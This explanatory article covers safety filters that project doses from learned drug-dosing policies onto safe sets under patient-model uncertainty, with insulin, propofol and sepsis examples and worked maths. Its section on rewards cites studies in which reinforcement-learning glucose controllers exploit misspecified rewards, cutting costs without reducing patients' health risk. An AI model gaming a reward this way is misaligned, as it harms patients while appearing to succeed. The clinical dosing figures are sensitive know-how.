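# Projecting a Learned Dosing Policy onto a Safe Set When the Patient Model Is Uncertain

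## Automated dosing, patient models and learned policies

In automated dosing, a computer uses repeated measurements of a patient to decide how much of a drug to give. The best-known example is the artificial pancreas, which adjusts insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Anaesthetists use a related method, target-controlled infusion, in which a pump calculates the rate that should bring a drug to the concentration they set. Engineers wrote the rules in most of these systems by hand, but more recently researchers have trained algorithms to find a dosing rule from data or in a simulator. Such a rule, called a *learned policy*, can perform well on average and still propose a dangerous dose. To prevent this, control engineers use a *safety filter*, a second algorithm that checks each proposed dose against a mathematical model of the patient. If the filter cannot show that the dose is safe,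 it substitutes the closest dose it can show is safe. Because real patients differ from any model, the filter's safety guarantee is usually probabilistic.

### The feedback loop

A sensor reads the patient, an algorithm turns the reading into a dose, a pump delivers the dose, the body responds, and the next reading starts the cycle again. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists the same parts (patient, sensor, controller and pump) as the components of the UVA/Padova simulator, the most widely used computer model for testing insulin algorithms.

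Most of the difficulty comes from delay. In adults with type 1 diabetes, *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes* reported that insulin delivered under the skin took 79 minutes to reach peak effect during closed-loop treatment and 72 minutes with a conventional pump and sensor. A controller that doses every five minutes therefore makes about fifteen more decisions before the first dose peaks. If it reacts only to the current reading, it keeps adding insulin before earlier doses have taken full effect, and no pump can remove insulin once it is delivered. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, slow absorption still limits commercial systems, so users get the best results when they announce meals and dose before eating.

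### From dose to level to effect

To act before the body responds to a dose, a controller needs a *patient model*, a set of equations that predict the response. Pharmacologists divide the model into pharmacokinetics, which relates the dose to the drug level in the body, and pharmacodynamics, which relates that level to the drug's effect.

The simplest pharmacokinetic model, as Sahinovic, Struys and Absalom explain in *Clinical Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics of Propofol* (2018), has one compartment and two parameters: the volume V through which the drug appears to spread, and the clearance Cl, the volume of blood that the body frees of drug per unit of time. With infusion rate u, the level x obeys

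dx/dt = u/V − (Cl/V)·x

Under a constant infusion, the drug level settles at u/Cl. A patient with half the usual clearance therefore reaches twice the usual level on the same infusion, but takes longer to get there.

Propofol, the most common intravenous anaesthetic, needs more compartments. Aubouin-Pairault, Fiacchini and Dang (2023), in *Automated Multi-Drugs Administration During Total Intravenous Anesthesia Using Multi-Model Predictive Control*, use blood, muscle and fat, plus a virtual "effect site" that stands for the brain. The drug enters the blood, leaves it by clearance, and moves back and forth between the blood and the two tissues:

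dx₁/dt = u/V₁ − (k₁₀ + k₁₂ + k₁₃)·x₁ + k₁₂·x₂ + k₁₃·x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the levels in blood, muscle and fat, k₁₀ is clearance divided by blood volume, and the other constants are exchange rates. Raymond, Moussa and colleagues note in *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics* (2025) that muscle responds about 10 times more slowly than blood, and fat about 100 times more slowly. So after a long infusion, both tissues hold drug that slowly returns to the blood when the pump stops.

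The effect-site level x₄ follows the blood level with a lag:

dx₄/dt = kₑ·(x₁ − x₄)

Aubouin-Pairault's model has kₑ = 0.456 per minute, so with a steady blood level the gap halves every 1.5 minutes. *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs* (Vandemoortele, Hannivoort and colleagues, 2022) reviews the Eleveld model, which its developers fitted to data from 1,033 people. That model's kₑ is 0.146 per minute at 70 kg, so the gap takes 4.7 minutes to halve. Modellers fit this constant together with the rest of their equations, so the two values are not strictly comparable. Still, a threefold disagreement about the delay of such a well-studied drug is a reason to be cautious about trusting any one model.

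The effect itself comes from brain waves. The bispectral index (BIS) condenses the electroencephalogram into a number from 0, no cortical activity, to 100, fully awake. A Hill curve, an S-shaped function, links the effect-site level to it. For propofol alone:

BIS = E₀ / (1 + (x₄/C₅₀)^γ)

E₀ is the value before any drug, C₅₀ is the drug level that produces half the full effect, and γ is the steepness of the curve. Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues take E₀ = 97.4, C₅₀ = 4.47 mg/L and γ = 1.43 as typical. The usual target band during surgery is 40 to 60. *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (Raymond, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) aims for the midpoint, 50. With the typical values, the band corresponds to an effect-site level between about 3.2 and 5.8 mg/L. Converting a limit on effect into a limit on drug level this way requires knowing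 the patient's curve.

Insulin follows the same plan with different chemistry. In the Bergman minimal model, a compact and much-used description, insulin in the blood slowly builds up an "insulin action" X, and X determines how fast glucose G leaves the blood:

dX/dt = −p₂·X + p₃·(I − I_b)

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X)·G + p₁·G_b + meals

I is the insulin level, I_b and G_b are resting values, and p₁ to p₃ differ from person to person. X adds the delay to the model, as the effect site does for propofol. The UVA/Padova simulator is far more detailed, and each set of parameter values in it is a *virtual patient*. Its open-source version has 30 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children, according to *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal tests of insulin algorithms.

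An international consensus from 2019, summarised in *Time in range*, recommends that most adults with diabetes spend more than 70% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, less than 4% below 70 and less than 1% below 54. These targets allow just under an hour a day below 70 and about fourteen minutes below 54. At 54 mg/dL, the brain begins to run short of glucose; *Development of a clinical automatic calculation of hypoglycemia during hemodialysis risk* cites the American Diabetes Association's standards, which call for immediate action at that level. For frail patients, the consensus recommends less than 1% of the time below 70 and accepts more time above 180.

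### Policies that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an algorithm by trial and error on sequences of decisions. At each step the algorithm observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

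Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + β·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward r plus the best estimate available from the next state s′. The constant α sets the size of the correction, and β sets the weight given to future rewards. When the bracket stays near zero, the estimates have stopped changing and the policy picks the action with the highest Q.

Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, describes how reinforcement learning can be used to dose propofol. Every five seconds the algorithm either gives a dose or does not, and the reward rises as the BIS nears its target. Two minutes contain 24 such decisions and therefore more than 16 million possible sequences, too many to try one by one. Reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it can search a space this large. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Toward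 adaptive therapeutic timing*, also consider it well suited to treatments in which early doses affect what later doses can achieve. For insulin, *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) notes that conventional controllers have trouble with nonlinear insulin dynamics, irregular meals and large differences between patients.

The propofol study was theoretical, and its algorithm was trained on the true equations of the patients it was then tested on. Those equations are not available for real patients. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (Zarei and Torgerson, 2025) covered 26 articles and found that learned controllers generally stayed closer to their targets than conventional ones, but mostly in simulation or on past records. At least five of the 26 articles are themselves reviews, so there is less evidence than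 the count suggests.

### Why a good reward does not rule out an overdose

If safety in insulin dosing is left to the reward, the reward has to penalise both high and low glucose, and insulin that corrects high glucose risks causing low glucose. Ideally hypoglycaemia would never occur, but *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) concedes that in practice nobody can exclude it completely, so the designer must decide how heavily to penalise each harm relative to the other. The same paper varied the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin is taken to cover, a setting used to calculate the mealtime dose. In simulation, low values caused frequent hypoglycaemia, while high values reduced it but let glucose run high.

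A policy trained with a penalty for overdoses will still risk one if the expected reward is large enough. Suppose each hour in the target band earns 1 point and an overdose loses 100. A bolder policy that adds 0.2 hours in the band and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an overdose gains 0.2 points and has an expected loss of 0.1, so training favours it. With a penalty of 1,000, training would no longer favour it, but the designer still would not know how often the finished policy overdoses, because the penalty does not fix that frequency.

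Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents in four settings, including blood glucose control, on rewards that only approximated the real goal. More capable agents often scored higher on the approximate reward while doing worse on the real goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a glucose simulation with a reward based on the cost of insulin and hospital visits. The policy that maximised this reward lowered those costs without reducing the patient's overall health risk.

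Penalizing specific dangers more heavily helps up to a point. Zarei and Torgerson describe a propofol controller whose designers gave strongly negative values to any infusion above 200 µg/kg per minute and to any action that produced low blood pressure in the simulator. The infusion penalty applies to every patient, but the blood-pressure penalty covers only the falls that occurred in simulated patients, so the policy has not learned about patients more sensitive than those.

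### Noise, differences between patients, and change within one patient

Predictions can be wrong for several reasons, which need different remedies. *Measurement noise* is error in the reading. For example, a glucose sensor sits in the fluid between cells, and *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes its readings as a noisy proxy for blood glucose. Averaging several readings reduces random noise but adds some delay. *Between-patient variation* is a difference in parameters from one patient to another. If a patient clears a drug slowly, a model of the average patient errs in the same direction hour after hour, and averaging readings does not correct this. *Within-patient variation* is change in one person's parameters over time, which makes earlier estimates out of date.

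Published figures for between-patient variation differ widely between drugs. *Population pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model of propofol in adolescents undergoing scoliosis surgery* estimated propofol's Hill curve from surgical patients, and *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements* measured the insulin needs of 55 adults with type 1 diabetes. The figures for piperacillin, an antibiotic, come from the population model used in a simulation, *Closed-loop control of continuous piperacillin delivery*.

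| Parameter | Typical value | Spread between patients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol, half-effect level | 4.47 mg/L | log SD 0.18 | Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues |
| Propofol, half-effect level, adolescents | 3.51 mg/L | 25% | *Population pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model of propofol in adolescents undergoing scoliosis surgery* |
| Propofol, steepness of Hill curve | 1.43 | log SD 0.30 | Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues |
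| Propofol, clearance | 1.64 L/min | log SD 0.16 | Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues |
| Piperacillin, clearance | 14.0 L/h | 60% | *Closed-loop control of continuous piperacillin delivery* |
| Piperacillin, volume | 17.0 L | 47% | *Closed-loop control of continuous piperacillin delivery* |
| Insulin need overnight | 0.13 U/kg | range 0.04–0.28 | *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements* |

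Percentages are standard deviations relative to the mean. A log SD of 0.18 puts about two thirds of patients within a factor of 1.2 of the typical value. At the effect-site level that holds the typical patient at a BIS of 50, about 4.3 mg/L, a patient whose C₅₀ is two log SDs lower has a BIS of about 38, which is below the band. Age explains some of the spread. Vandemoortele and colleagues report that C₅₀ in the Eleveld model falls from 3.4 mg/L at age 20 to 2.3 mg/L at age 80.

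Even after such corrections, a model that is almost unbiased for a population can be badly wrong for an individual patient. *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model* (Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of predicted and measured BIS in 40 patients under anaesthesia. The median error was −1.9 units across the whole group, but it ranged from −18.5 to 24.3 in individual patients. In nearly half of them, the typical size of the error exceeded 10 units, which is half the width of the target band.

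*Coming of age* reports that one person's insulin needs vary by about 30% overnight and 20% during waking hours, and at the extremes range from a third to three times the planned delivery, even without illness. The 55 adults varied more, with each person's hourly overnight need having a standard deviation above 63% of its mean. Part of that difference is probably due to measuring by the hour, since swings within a single hour have no time to cancel out.

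Simulators were slow to include this variation. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of UVA/Padova, the same meal gave an identical glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner; the 2017 version added a daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity. Other researchers add the variation themselves. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* moves two sensitivity parameters up and down by 30% over the day and redraws the absorption rates within 30% after each meal. These changes are much smaller than a swing from a third to three times baseline, so a controller that copes with them has not been tested on the most difficult days.

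### A running example

An invented drug keeps the arithmetic small enough to follow by hand. Its level in the blood changes in hourly steps:

x(k+1) = 0.8·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Here x(k) is the level at hour k in mg/L, and u(k) is that hour's dose, expressed as the rise in level it produces, which cannot be negative. The noise w(k) is the part of the hour's change that the model does not predict. It is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 mg/L, and is independent from one hour to the next. The upper limit is 10 mg/L. In the basic version the sensor reads the level exactly, so w(k) is a disturbance in the body, not a measurement error.

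This is the one-compartment model in hourly form. The body removes a fifth of the drug each hour, which gives a half-life of 3.1 hours. Without noise, the drug level under a constant dose u settles at 5u, so 1.6 mg/L per hour holds it at 8 mg/L, comfortably under the limit.

The factor of 0.8 varies between patients. In a patient who clears the drug half as fast, it is about 0.9, and the same hourly dose raises the level toward 16 mg/L. Starting from 8, the level reaches 8.8 after one hour, 9.5 after two and 10.2 after three. The factor can also change within one patient. If failing kidneys raise it from 0.8 in the morning to 0.9 by evening, the dose that was right in the morning pushes the level over the limit during the night.

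## Which doses are safe, and why a dose cap is not enough

A pump controls the dose, but harm comes from the dose's later effect on the patient. A *dose limit* restricts what the pump may deliver, such as no more than 3 units of insulin in five minutes. An *outcome limit* restricts the patient's state, such as no glucose below 70 mg/dL. A dose limit can be checked from the proposed dose alone, whereas checking an outcome limit requires a prediction from a patient model that may be wrong. This makes dose limits attractive, and recent studies of automated dosing rely on them heavily.

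### Projecting onto a dose limit

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, built an insulin controller whose last layer enforces dose limits and nothing else. Before that layer, a neural network predicts glucose, and a planner searches for the sequence of doses with the lowest predicted cost, giving extra weight to the worst fifth of simulated outcomes. The last layer permits only doses a that satisfy

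0 ≤ a ≤ a_max and |a − a_prev| ≤ Δ_max

Here a_prev is the dose delivered five minutes earlier, a_max is 3.0 units and Δ_max is 0.75 units. The layer then projects the proposal onto the permitted doses:

a_delivered = the permitted a with the smallest (a − a_proposed)²

For a single drug, the permitted doses form an interval. If a proposed dose is outside the interval, projection replaces it with the nearer endpoint. Otherwise, the dose stays the same. After a dose of 1.0 unit, the interval runs from 0.25 to 1.75 units, so projection reduces a proposed dose of 2.5 units to 1.75.

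Neither bound depends on glucose. The virtual patients used an average of 46.2 units a day, or 0.16 per five-minute cycle, so the cap of 3.0 units per cycle is almost 19 times the average dose. Starting from zero, the pump could deliver 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 units in the first three cycles and 3.0 in each cycle after that. It would deliver 31.5 units in an hour, about two thirds of the average daily dose, without breaking either bound. Zhang and colleagues state that the projection "does not guarantee a safe future glucose trajectory".

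Simulations by Zhang and colleagues support this. Ten virtual patients spent 77.6% of the time in range and 3.8% below 70 mg/dL, just inside the consensus target of 4%. But the worst-affected fifth of patients spent 11.0% of the time below 70, more than two and a half hours a day, and this rose to 37.4% when 5% of sensor readings went missing at random. Zhang and colleagues also applied the same layer to two policies trained by reinforcement learning, and those patients spent 25.8% and 34.7% of the time below 70. The paper's paired comparison implies lower figures, about 14% and 24%, still several times the target.

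In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the layer changed every proposal, by 1.665 units on average. The layer always moves a changed proposal to an end of the permitted interval. If insulin use in that run was close to the average, most delivered doses must therefore have been zero, so the planner was mostly proposing negative doses. One likely reason is that the planner projects each candidate before scoring it, so a proposal far outside the bounds scores no worse than one at the edge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the changes were due to restrictive bounds, aggressive or poorly calibrated proposals, or both. When they fitted the bounds to each patient's insulin sensitivity, the share of changed proposals fell to 72% and the time below 70 fell to 3.2%.

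### Counting breaches of the filter's own rule

A policy whose doses are projected onto a limit will show few or no breaches of that limit, even if the patient does badly. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, trained a policy on hospital records to dose propofol together with ketamine, another anaesthetic. They projected its proposed doses onto caps of 100 µg/kg per minute for propofol and 20 for ketamine, and also limited how fast either rate could change. The policy broke a hard limit 4.2% of the time without the projection and never with it. Yet mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg 13.8% of the time without the projection and 14.2% with it. Time in the target band of 65 to 90 mmHg rose slightly, from 69.4% to 71.8%. All these figures come from running the policies in a model learned from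 records, not from treating patients.

The same question arises for a filter that appears to have almost eliminated unsafe treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) trained a policy to choose these doses and added a filter that checks each choice against clinical guidelines. They then counted violations of four constraints from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines. The filter changed about 21% of decisions and cut the violation rate from 22.88% to 0.41%.

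Those violations are almost certainly breaches of the rules that the filter enforces. Zhang and Mi describe both the filter and the count in terms of the guidelines, and the numbers are consistent with this reading. The filter changed about 21 decisions in every hundred, and about 22 violations in every hundred disappeared. The drop is good evidence that the filter works as programmed, but not that fewer patients come to harm.

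The survival figures are less encouraging. Zhang and Mi report 78.4% survival for the learned policy on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports 78% survival when treatments are chosen at random and 88% under the best possible policy.

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark is also poorly suited to studying overdoses. Choudhary and colleagues used the records of about 17,000 patients to estimate how 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses affect patients in 716 possible states. If clinicians used a combination fewer than about 20 times in a given state, the benchmark assigns it the average effect of the more common ones, so a rare and dangerous dose looks like an ordinary one. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about medical practice from the benchmark.

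### How permitted doses add up

Suppose the pump in the running example may deliver at most 3 mg/L per hour. Starting from a level of zero and ignoring noise, a policy that always gives the maximum produces levels of 3.0, 5.4, 7.3, 8.9 and 10.1 mg/L. Every dose is within the cap, but the fifth takes the patient over the limit of 10 mg/L.

A cap of 2 mg/L per hour solves this for the typical patient, whose level then never rises above 10, but the level takes eight hours to rise from zero to 8. The cap also fails for a patient who clears the drug half as fast, whose level rises toward 20. Protecting that patient too requires lowering the cap to 1, which keeps the typical patient's level from ever rising above 5, so no fixed cap suits both patients.

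Insulin controllers respond by estimating *insulin on board*, the part of earlier doses that is still active. *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) adds up past doses after multiplying each by the fraction still active:

fraction active = (6 hours − time since the dose) / 6 hours

A dose of 6 units given two hours ago counts as 4 units, and one given five hours ago counts as 1. The total determines the maximum dose of basal insulin, the background insulin that the pump delivers. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas* (2022) uses a simpler sum. It limits each bolus, a discrete extra dose, according to all the boluses given in the previous eleven five-minute intervals, which caps the bolus insulin in any one hour. A suitable hourly limit would have ruled out the 31.5 units that the bounds of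 Zhang and colleagues allow.

Some designs also make the limit depend on glucose. In the *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), the maximum dose depends on insulin on board and the patient's total daily basal insulin. The limit is stricter at lower glucose levels, and delivery stops when glucose is low or dropping fast. A review, *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019), reports that pausing the pump when a model predicts hypoglycaemia greatly reduces the risk of overnight hypoglycaemia, even if the pump automates nothing else.

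An insulin-on-board estimate is a simple patient model, and it can be wrong. If a patient's insulin fades over eight hours, a quarter of a dose is still active when the six-hour formula counts it as gone. Even a correct estimate isn't enough to tell whether the next dose is safe, because 4 units may be right after a large meal and far too much at bedtime. To judge that, the controller has to predict glucose. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* rejects any sequence of doses that takes predicted glucose below 54 mg/dL. If it rejects every sequence, a separate safety controller chooses the dose. In simulated adults, time in range was 72.5%, slightly more than with the baseline algorithm, and severe events did not increase. The check limits glucose rather than the dose, but it treats the prediction as exact.

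### Invariance and the safe set

A prediction covers a limited time, and a patient can be within the clinical limits when it ends but certain to cross them soon after. *Invariance* addresses this problem. Here, a set of patient states is invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed dose keeps the patient in the set. If the whole set also lies within the clinical limits, a patient who starts inside it can stay within those limits indefinitely. The largest such set is the safe set.

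In the running example without noise, the safe set is every level from 0 to 10 mg/L. The proof is short:

1. Take any level x between 0 and 10. If the pump stops, the next level is 0.8x, which lies between 0 and 8. So from every level in the set, at least one allowed dose keeps the patient in it.
2. Let the filter accept a dose u only if 0.8x + u ≤ 10. The next level is then in the set too.
3. Step 1 applies again at the new level, and at every level after that, so the filter never runs out of safe doses.

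The filter's backup plan is to stop the drug. It may seldom do so, but it can allow larger doses because stopping remains possible. Unlike a fixed cap, the largest dose it allows depends on how much drug is already in the blood. At a blood level of 8 mg/L, the filter accepts doses up to 3.6 mg/L, so it projects a proposed dose of 5 mg/L down to 3.6 mg/L. At a blood level of 10 mg/L, it accepts doses up to 2 mg/L.

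With noise, the proof no longer holds for certain. Starting from 10 mg/L with the pump off, the next level stays within the limit only if the noise is below 2 mg/L. That is four standard deviations, so a breach is very unlikely but possible. A dose that takes the predicted level exactly to 10 mg/L is a more immediate problem, because noise then pushes the real level over the limit half the time.

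### What is special about drugs

In the running example, it hardly matters that a pump cannot take drug back, because the level starts falling as soon as the pump stops. Suppose instead that a nurse injects the drug under the skin, and half of what remains there enters the blood each hour. With d for the amount under the skin, in the same units as the level, the equations without noise are

x(k+1) = 0.8·x(k) + 0.5·d(k)

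d(k+1) = 0.5·d(k) + u(k)

A patient with 6 mg/L in the blood and 10 under the skin is currently well below the limit. Even with no further injections, the blood level rises to 9.8 after one hour and 10.3 after two, which is over the limit. The patient was therefore outside the safe set from the start, but a filter that looked only one hour ahead would not have detected this. At a blood level of 6, the patient can stay within the limit only if no more than about 9.4 is under the skin.

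A second drug can sometimes counteract the first. The dual-hormone artificial pancreas can give glucagon, which raises glucose, as well as insulin. But its designers limit the amount of glucagon in any two-hour period, so glucagon cannot offset an arbitrarily large dose of insulin.

Stopping a drug can also do harm. Without enough insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can lead to coma and death. A patient whose propofol stops during surgery may wake up. For sepsis, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* defined four undesirable scenarios, which cover giving too little or too much of both fluids and vasopressors. These scenarios came from the literature and expert opinion, because experts disagree on safe limits and there is no good simulator for finding them. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement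 Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) tries to infer safety constraints from records of how clinicians treated patients.

Stopping the pump is not enough as a backup plan when the drug level also has a lower limit. Say the drug in the original running example stops working below 4 mg/L. If the pump stops at a level of 8, the level falls to 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and then 3.3 over the next four hours, so it stays above the lower limit for only three. A constant dose of 1.6 mg/L per hour keeps the level within both limits, because any level between 4 and 10 leads to a next level between 4.8 and 9.6. But this plan depends on the patient's clearance. In the patient who clears the drug half as fast, the same dose raises a level of 10 to 10.6. Stopping the pump keeps both patients within the upper limit, but keeping them within both limits requires a reasonably accurate patient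 model.

### Safety-preserving control of propofol

Propofol lowers blood pressure as well as consciousness, and the fall in blood pressure can be dangerous in frail patients. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues computed which patient states are safe when nobody knows exactly how strongly a patient will react (*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, 2018). They used nine blood-pressure models, each fitted to one at-risk patient. They limited the drug level to 10 mg/L in each of three compartments, the infusion rate to 600 mL per hour, and the fall in blood pressure to 30%, 40% or 50%.

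Control theorists call the set of safe states the *viability kernel*. Yousefi and colleagues compute it over a finite period, working backwards. Let K₀ be all states within the limits. Then repeat

Kₙ₊₁ = the states in K₀ from which some allowed infusion leads into Kₙ

After n rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the patient can stay within the limits for n more steps. In the injection example, the first round keeps the state with 6 mg/L in the blood and 10 under the skin, but the second removes it. For linear models and limits, each set is a polytope, a region with flat faces, which standard software can handle. The software often has to approximate the kernel, which can make the result more cautious than necessary.

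While the patient is well inside the kernel, a hand-tuned controller sets the infusion. At the boundary, a safety controller takes over and picks the infusion that pushes the state inward most strongly. Projection would instead change the proposed infusion as little as possible.

To cover all nine models, Yousefi and colleagues keep only the states that lie in every model's kernel. They prove that one safety controller then works for every model if it receives the patient's full state. The models may differ in their dynamics and *gain*, the strength of the response to a given infusion. A positive gain changes how far an infusion moves the state but not the direction, so the infusion that pushes the state inward most strongly is the same for every model.

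Older methods handle uncertain gain poorly because they represent all uncertainty as a disturbance added to the state. Yousefi and colleagues warn that this conversion can leave the kernel empty, as the running example shows. Suppose the pump can deliver up to 5 mg/L per hour and the patient's gain may be 50% higher or lower than the model's. Treated as an added disturbance, that uncertainty becomes an error of up to 2.5 mg/L every hour, even when the pump is off. In the worst case, this error alone drives the modeled level toward 12.5 mg/L, so no starting level counts as safe. This is wrong, because a pump that is off adds no drug at any gain. Treating the gain as a multiplier of the dose restores the full safe set from 0 to 10 mg/L.

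If the level must also stay above a lower limit, uncertainty about the gain can mean that no dosing plan fixed in advance is safe. To hold the level between 4 and 10 mg/L, a typical patient needs a constant dose between 0.8 and 2 mg/L per hour. A patient with three times the gain needs between 0.27 and 0.67. These ranges do not overlap, so no constant dose suits both patients. Even a fixed plan that varies the dose over time can work only if the gains differ by a factor of no more than 10/4, or 2.5. If they differ by more, the controller has to use measurements to adjust the dose to the patient.

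The propofol system avoided this conflict because it had no lower limit on the depth of anaesthesia. Zero infusion was always an option, and the system counted a patient who was still awake as safe. But in simulations, it did not always anaesthetise patients adequately. When the safety system used each patient's true model, all nine patients reached adequate anaesthesia if blood pressure was allowed to fall by 50%, but some did not at limits of 30% and 40%. When it had to protect against all nine models at once at the 50% limit, most patients never reached adequate anaesthesia, because the most sensitive model restricted the infusion for everyone.

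Yousefi and colleagues then used *falsification*, in which the system checks its models against each reading from the patient. It discards any model whose predicted fall in blood pressure differs from the measured fall by more than 17 percentage points, the largest error they had seen when fitting the models, and recomputes the kernel from the rest. If readings are missing, it discards nothing and stays as cautious as before. In the simulations, all nine patients now reached adequate anaesthesia with blood pressure within the limit, and the results were close to those with the true models. They also tried the discarding step on recorded data from real patients, and the first few minutes were enough to rule out the outlying models.

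The guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic, but it holds only if the patient's true model is one of the nine and the measurement error never exceeds the threshold. The first condition held automatically in the simulations because the virtual patients were the nine models. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may not be realistic in practice. If a real patient matches none of the models, falsification could discard the more sensitive ones early and leave only models that underestimate a later fall in blood pressure.

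## How model error and noise become a safety margin

The propofol system of Yousefi and colleagues has an absolute guarantee because its designers assumed a bound on every error. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a filter in the running example can only enforce a *chance constraint*, which requires the level at each hour to stay below 10 mg/L with at least a stated probability, such as 95%.

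Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, showed how to turn model error and noise into a safety margin for any learned policy. Their filter plans with a model that leaves out both, but holds the plan to a stricter limit than the real one. The gap between the two limits is the safety margin. They calculate it from a *tube*, a region around the planned state that contains the real state with the stated probability. They tested the whole filter, but only on a simulated car that was learning to follow a path on a narrow road.

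### Splitting the real state into a plan and an error

Let x be the patient's state and u the dose. The real state follows

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w_θ(k) + w_s(k)

A and B are the model's best estimates, and w_s is the noise. The model error w_θ is the prediction from this patient's true parameters θ minus the prediction from the estimated ones, for the same state and dose. In the running example, A is 0.8 and B is 1. A estimates the *retention factor*, the share of the level that remains after an hour. For a patient whose true retention factor is a, the model error is (a − 0.8)·x.

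The filter also tracks a *nominal state* z, which starts at the measured state and then follows the model alone:

z(k+1) = A·z(k) + B·v(k)

Here v is the planned dose. The pump delivers the planned dose plus a correction:

u(k) = v(k) + K·(x(k) − z(k))

With a negative feedback gain K, the pump gives less than planned when the real level is above the nominal one, and more when it is below. Write e for the error x − z. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

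e(k+1) = (A + BK)·e(k) + w_θ(k) + w_s(k)

The planned dose cancels out of this equation, so the learned policy can propose any dose without changing it, and engineers can bound the error before treatment starts. In the running example, an existing error shrinks to 0.8 of its size each hour without feedback, and to 0.5 with K = −0.3.

Because the equation is linear, the error is the sum of a noise part e_s and a model part e_m, which both start at zero:

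e_s(k+1) = (A + BK)·e_s(k) + w_s(k)

e_m(k+1) = (A + BK)·e_m(k) + w_θ(k)

Model error and noise need different treatment. Noise has a known distribution, and positive noise in some hours partly cancels negative noise in others. Model error depends on the state and the dose, and its distribution is unknown. In a patient who clears the drug slowly, it has the same sign every hour.

### Bounding the noise

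For the noise, Wabersich and colleagues use a *probabilistic reachable set*. If the error starts at zero, it lies in this set with at least the stated probability at each later hour, taken separately.

In the running example without feedback, the variance of e_s follows

variance next hour = 0.64 · variance now + 0.25

The standard deviation is 0.50 mg/L after one hour, 0.64 after two and 0.72 after three, and levels off at 0.83. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the 95% margin is 1.645 × 0.83, or 1.37 mg/L. The standard deviation is smaller in earlier hours, so the same margin is enough for them too.

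With several states, the variance becomes a covariance matrix Σ, which solves

Σ = (A + BK)·Σ·(A + BK)ᵀ + variance of w_s

The reachable set is then an ellipsoid, all errors with eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ c. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets*, give two choices of c for n states and probability p. If the noise is normal, c is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives c = n/(1 − p), which holds for noise of any shape. (Wabersich and colleagues print the ellipsoid without the inverse of Σ, which would make the tube narrower as the noise grew.)

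The margin must be wider when the shape of the noise distribution is unknown. For a propofol model with four states, a 95% ellipsoid extends 3.1 standard deviations in each direction if the noise is normal, and 8.9 under Chebyshev's inequality, which does not assume a shape. In the running example, Chebyshev's inequality widens the margin from 1.37 to 3.73 mg/L. Part of that increase comes from using an ellipsoid, which covers errors in both directions, although only upward errors matter for an overdose limit. Hewing and Zeilinger therefore recommend matching the set to the limit. For a single upper limit, they recommend a set with one boundary, which is the kind used to calculate the 1.37 mg/L margin.

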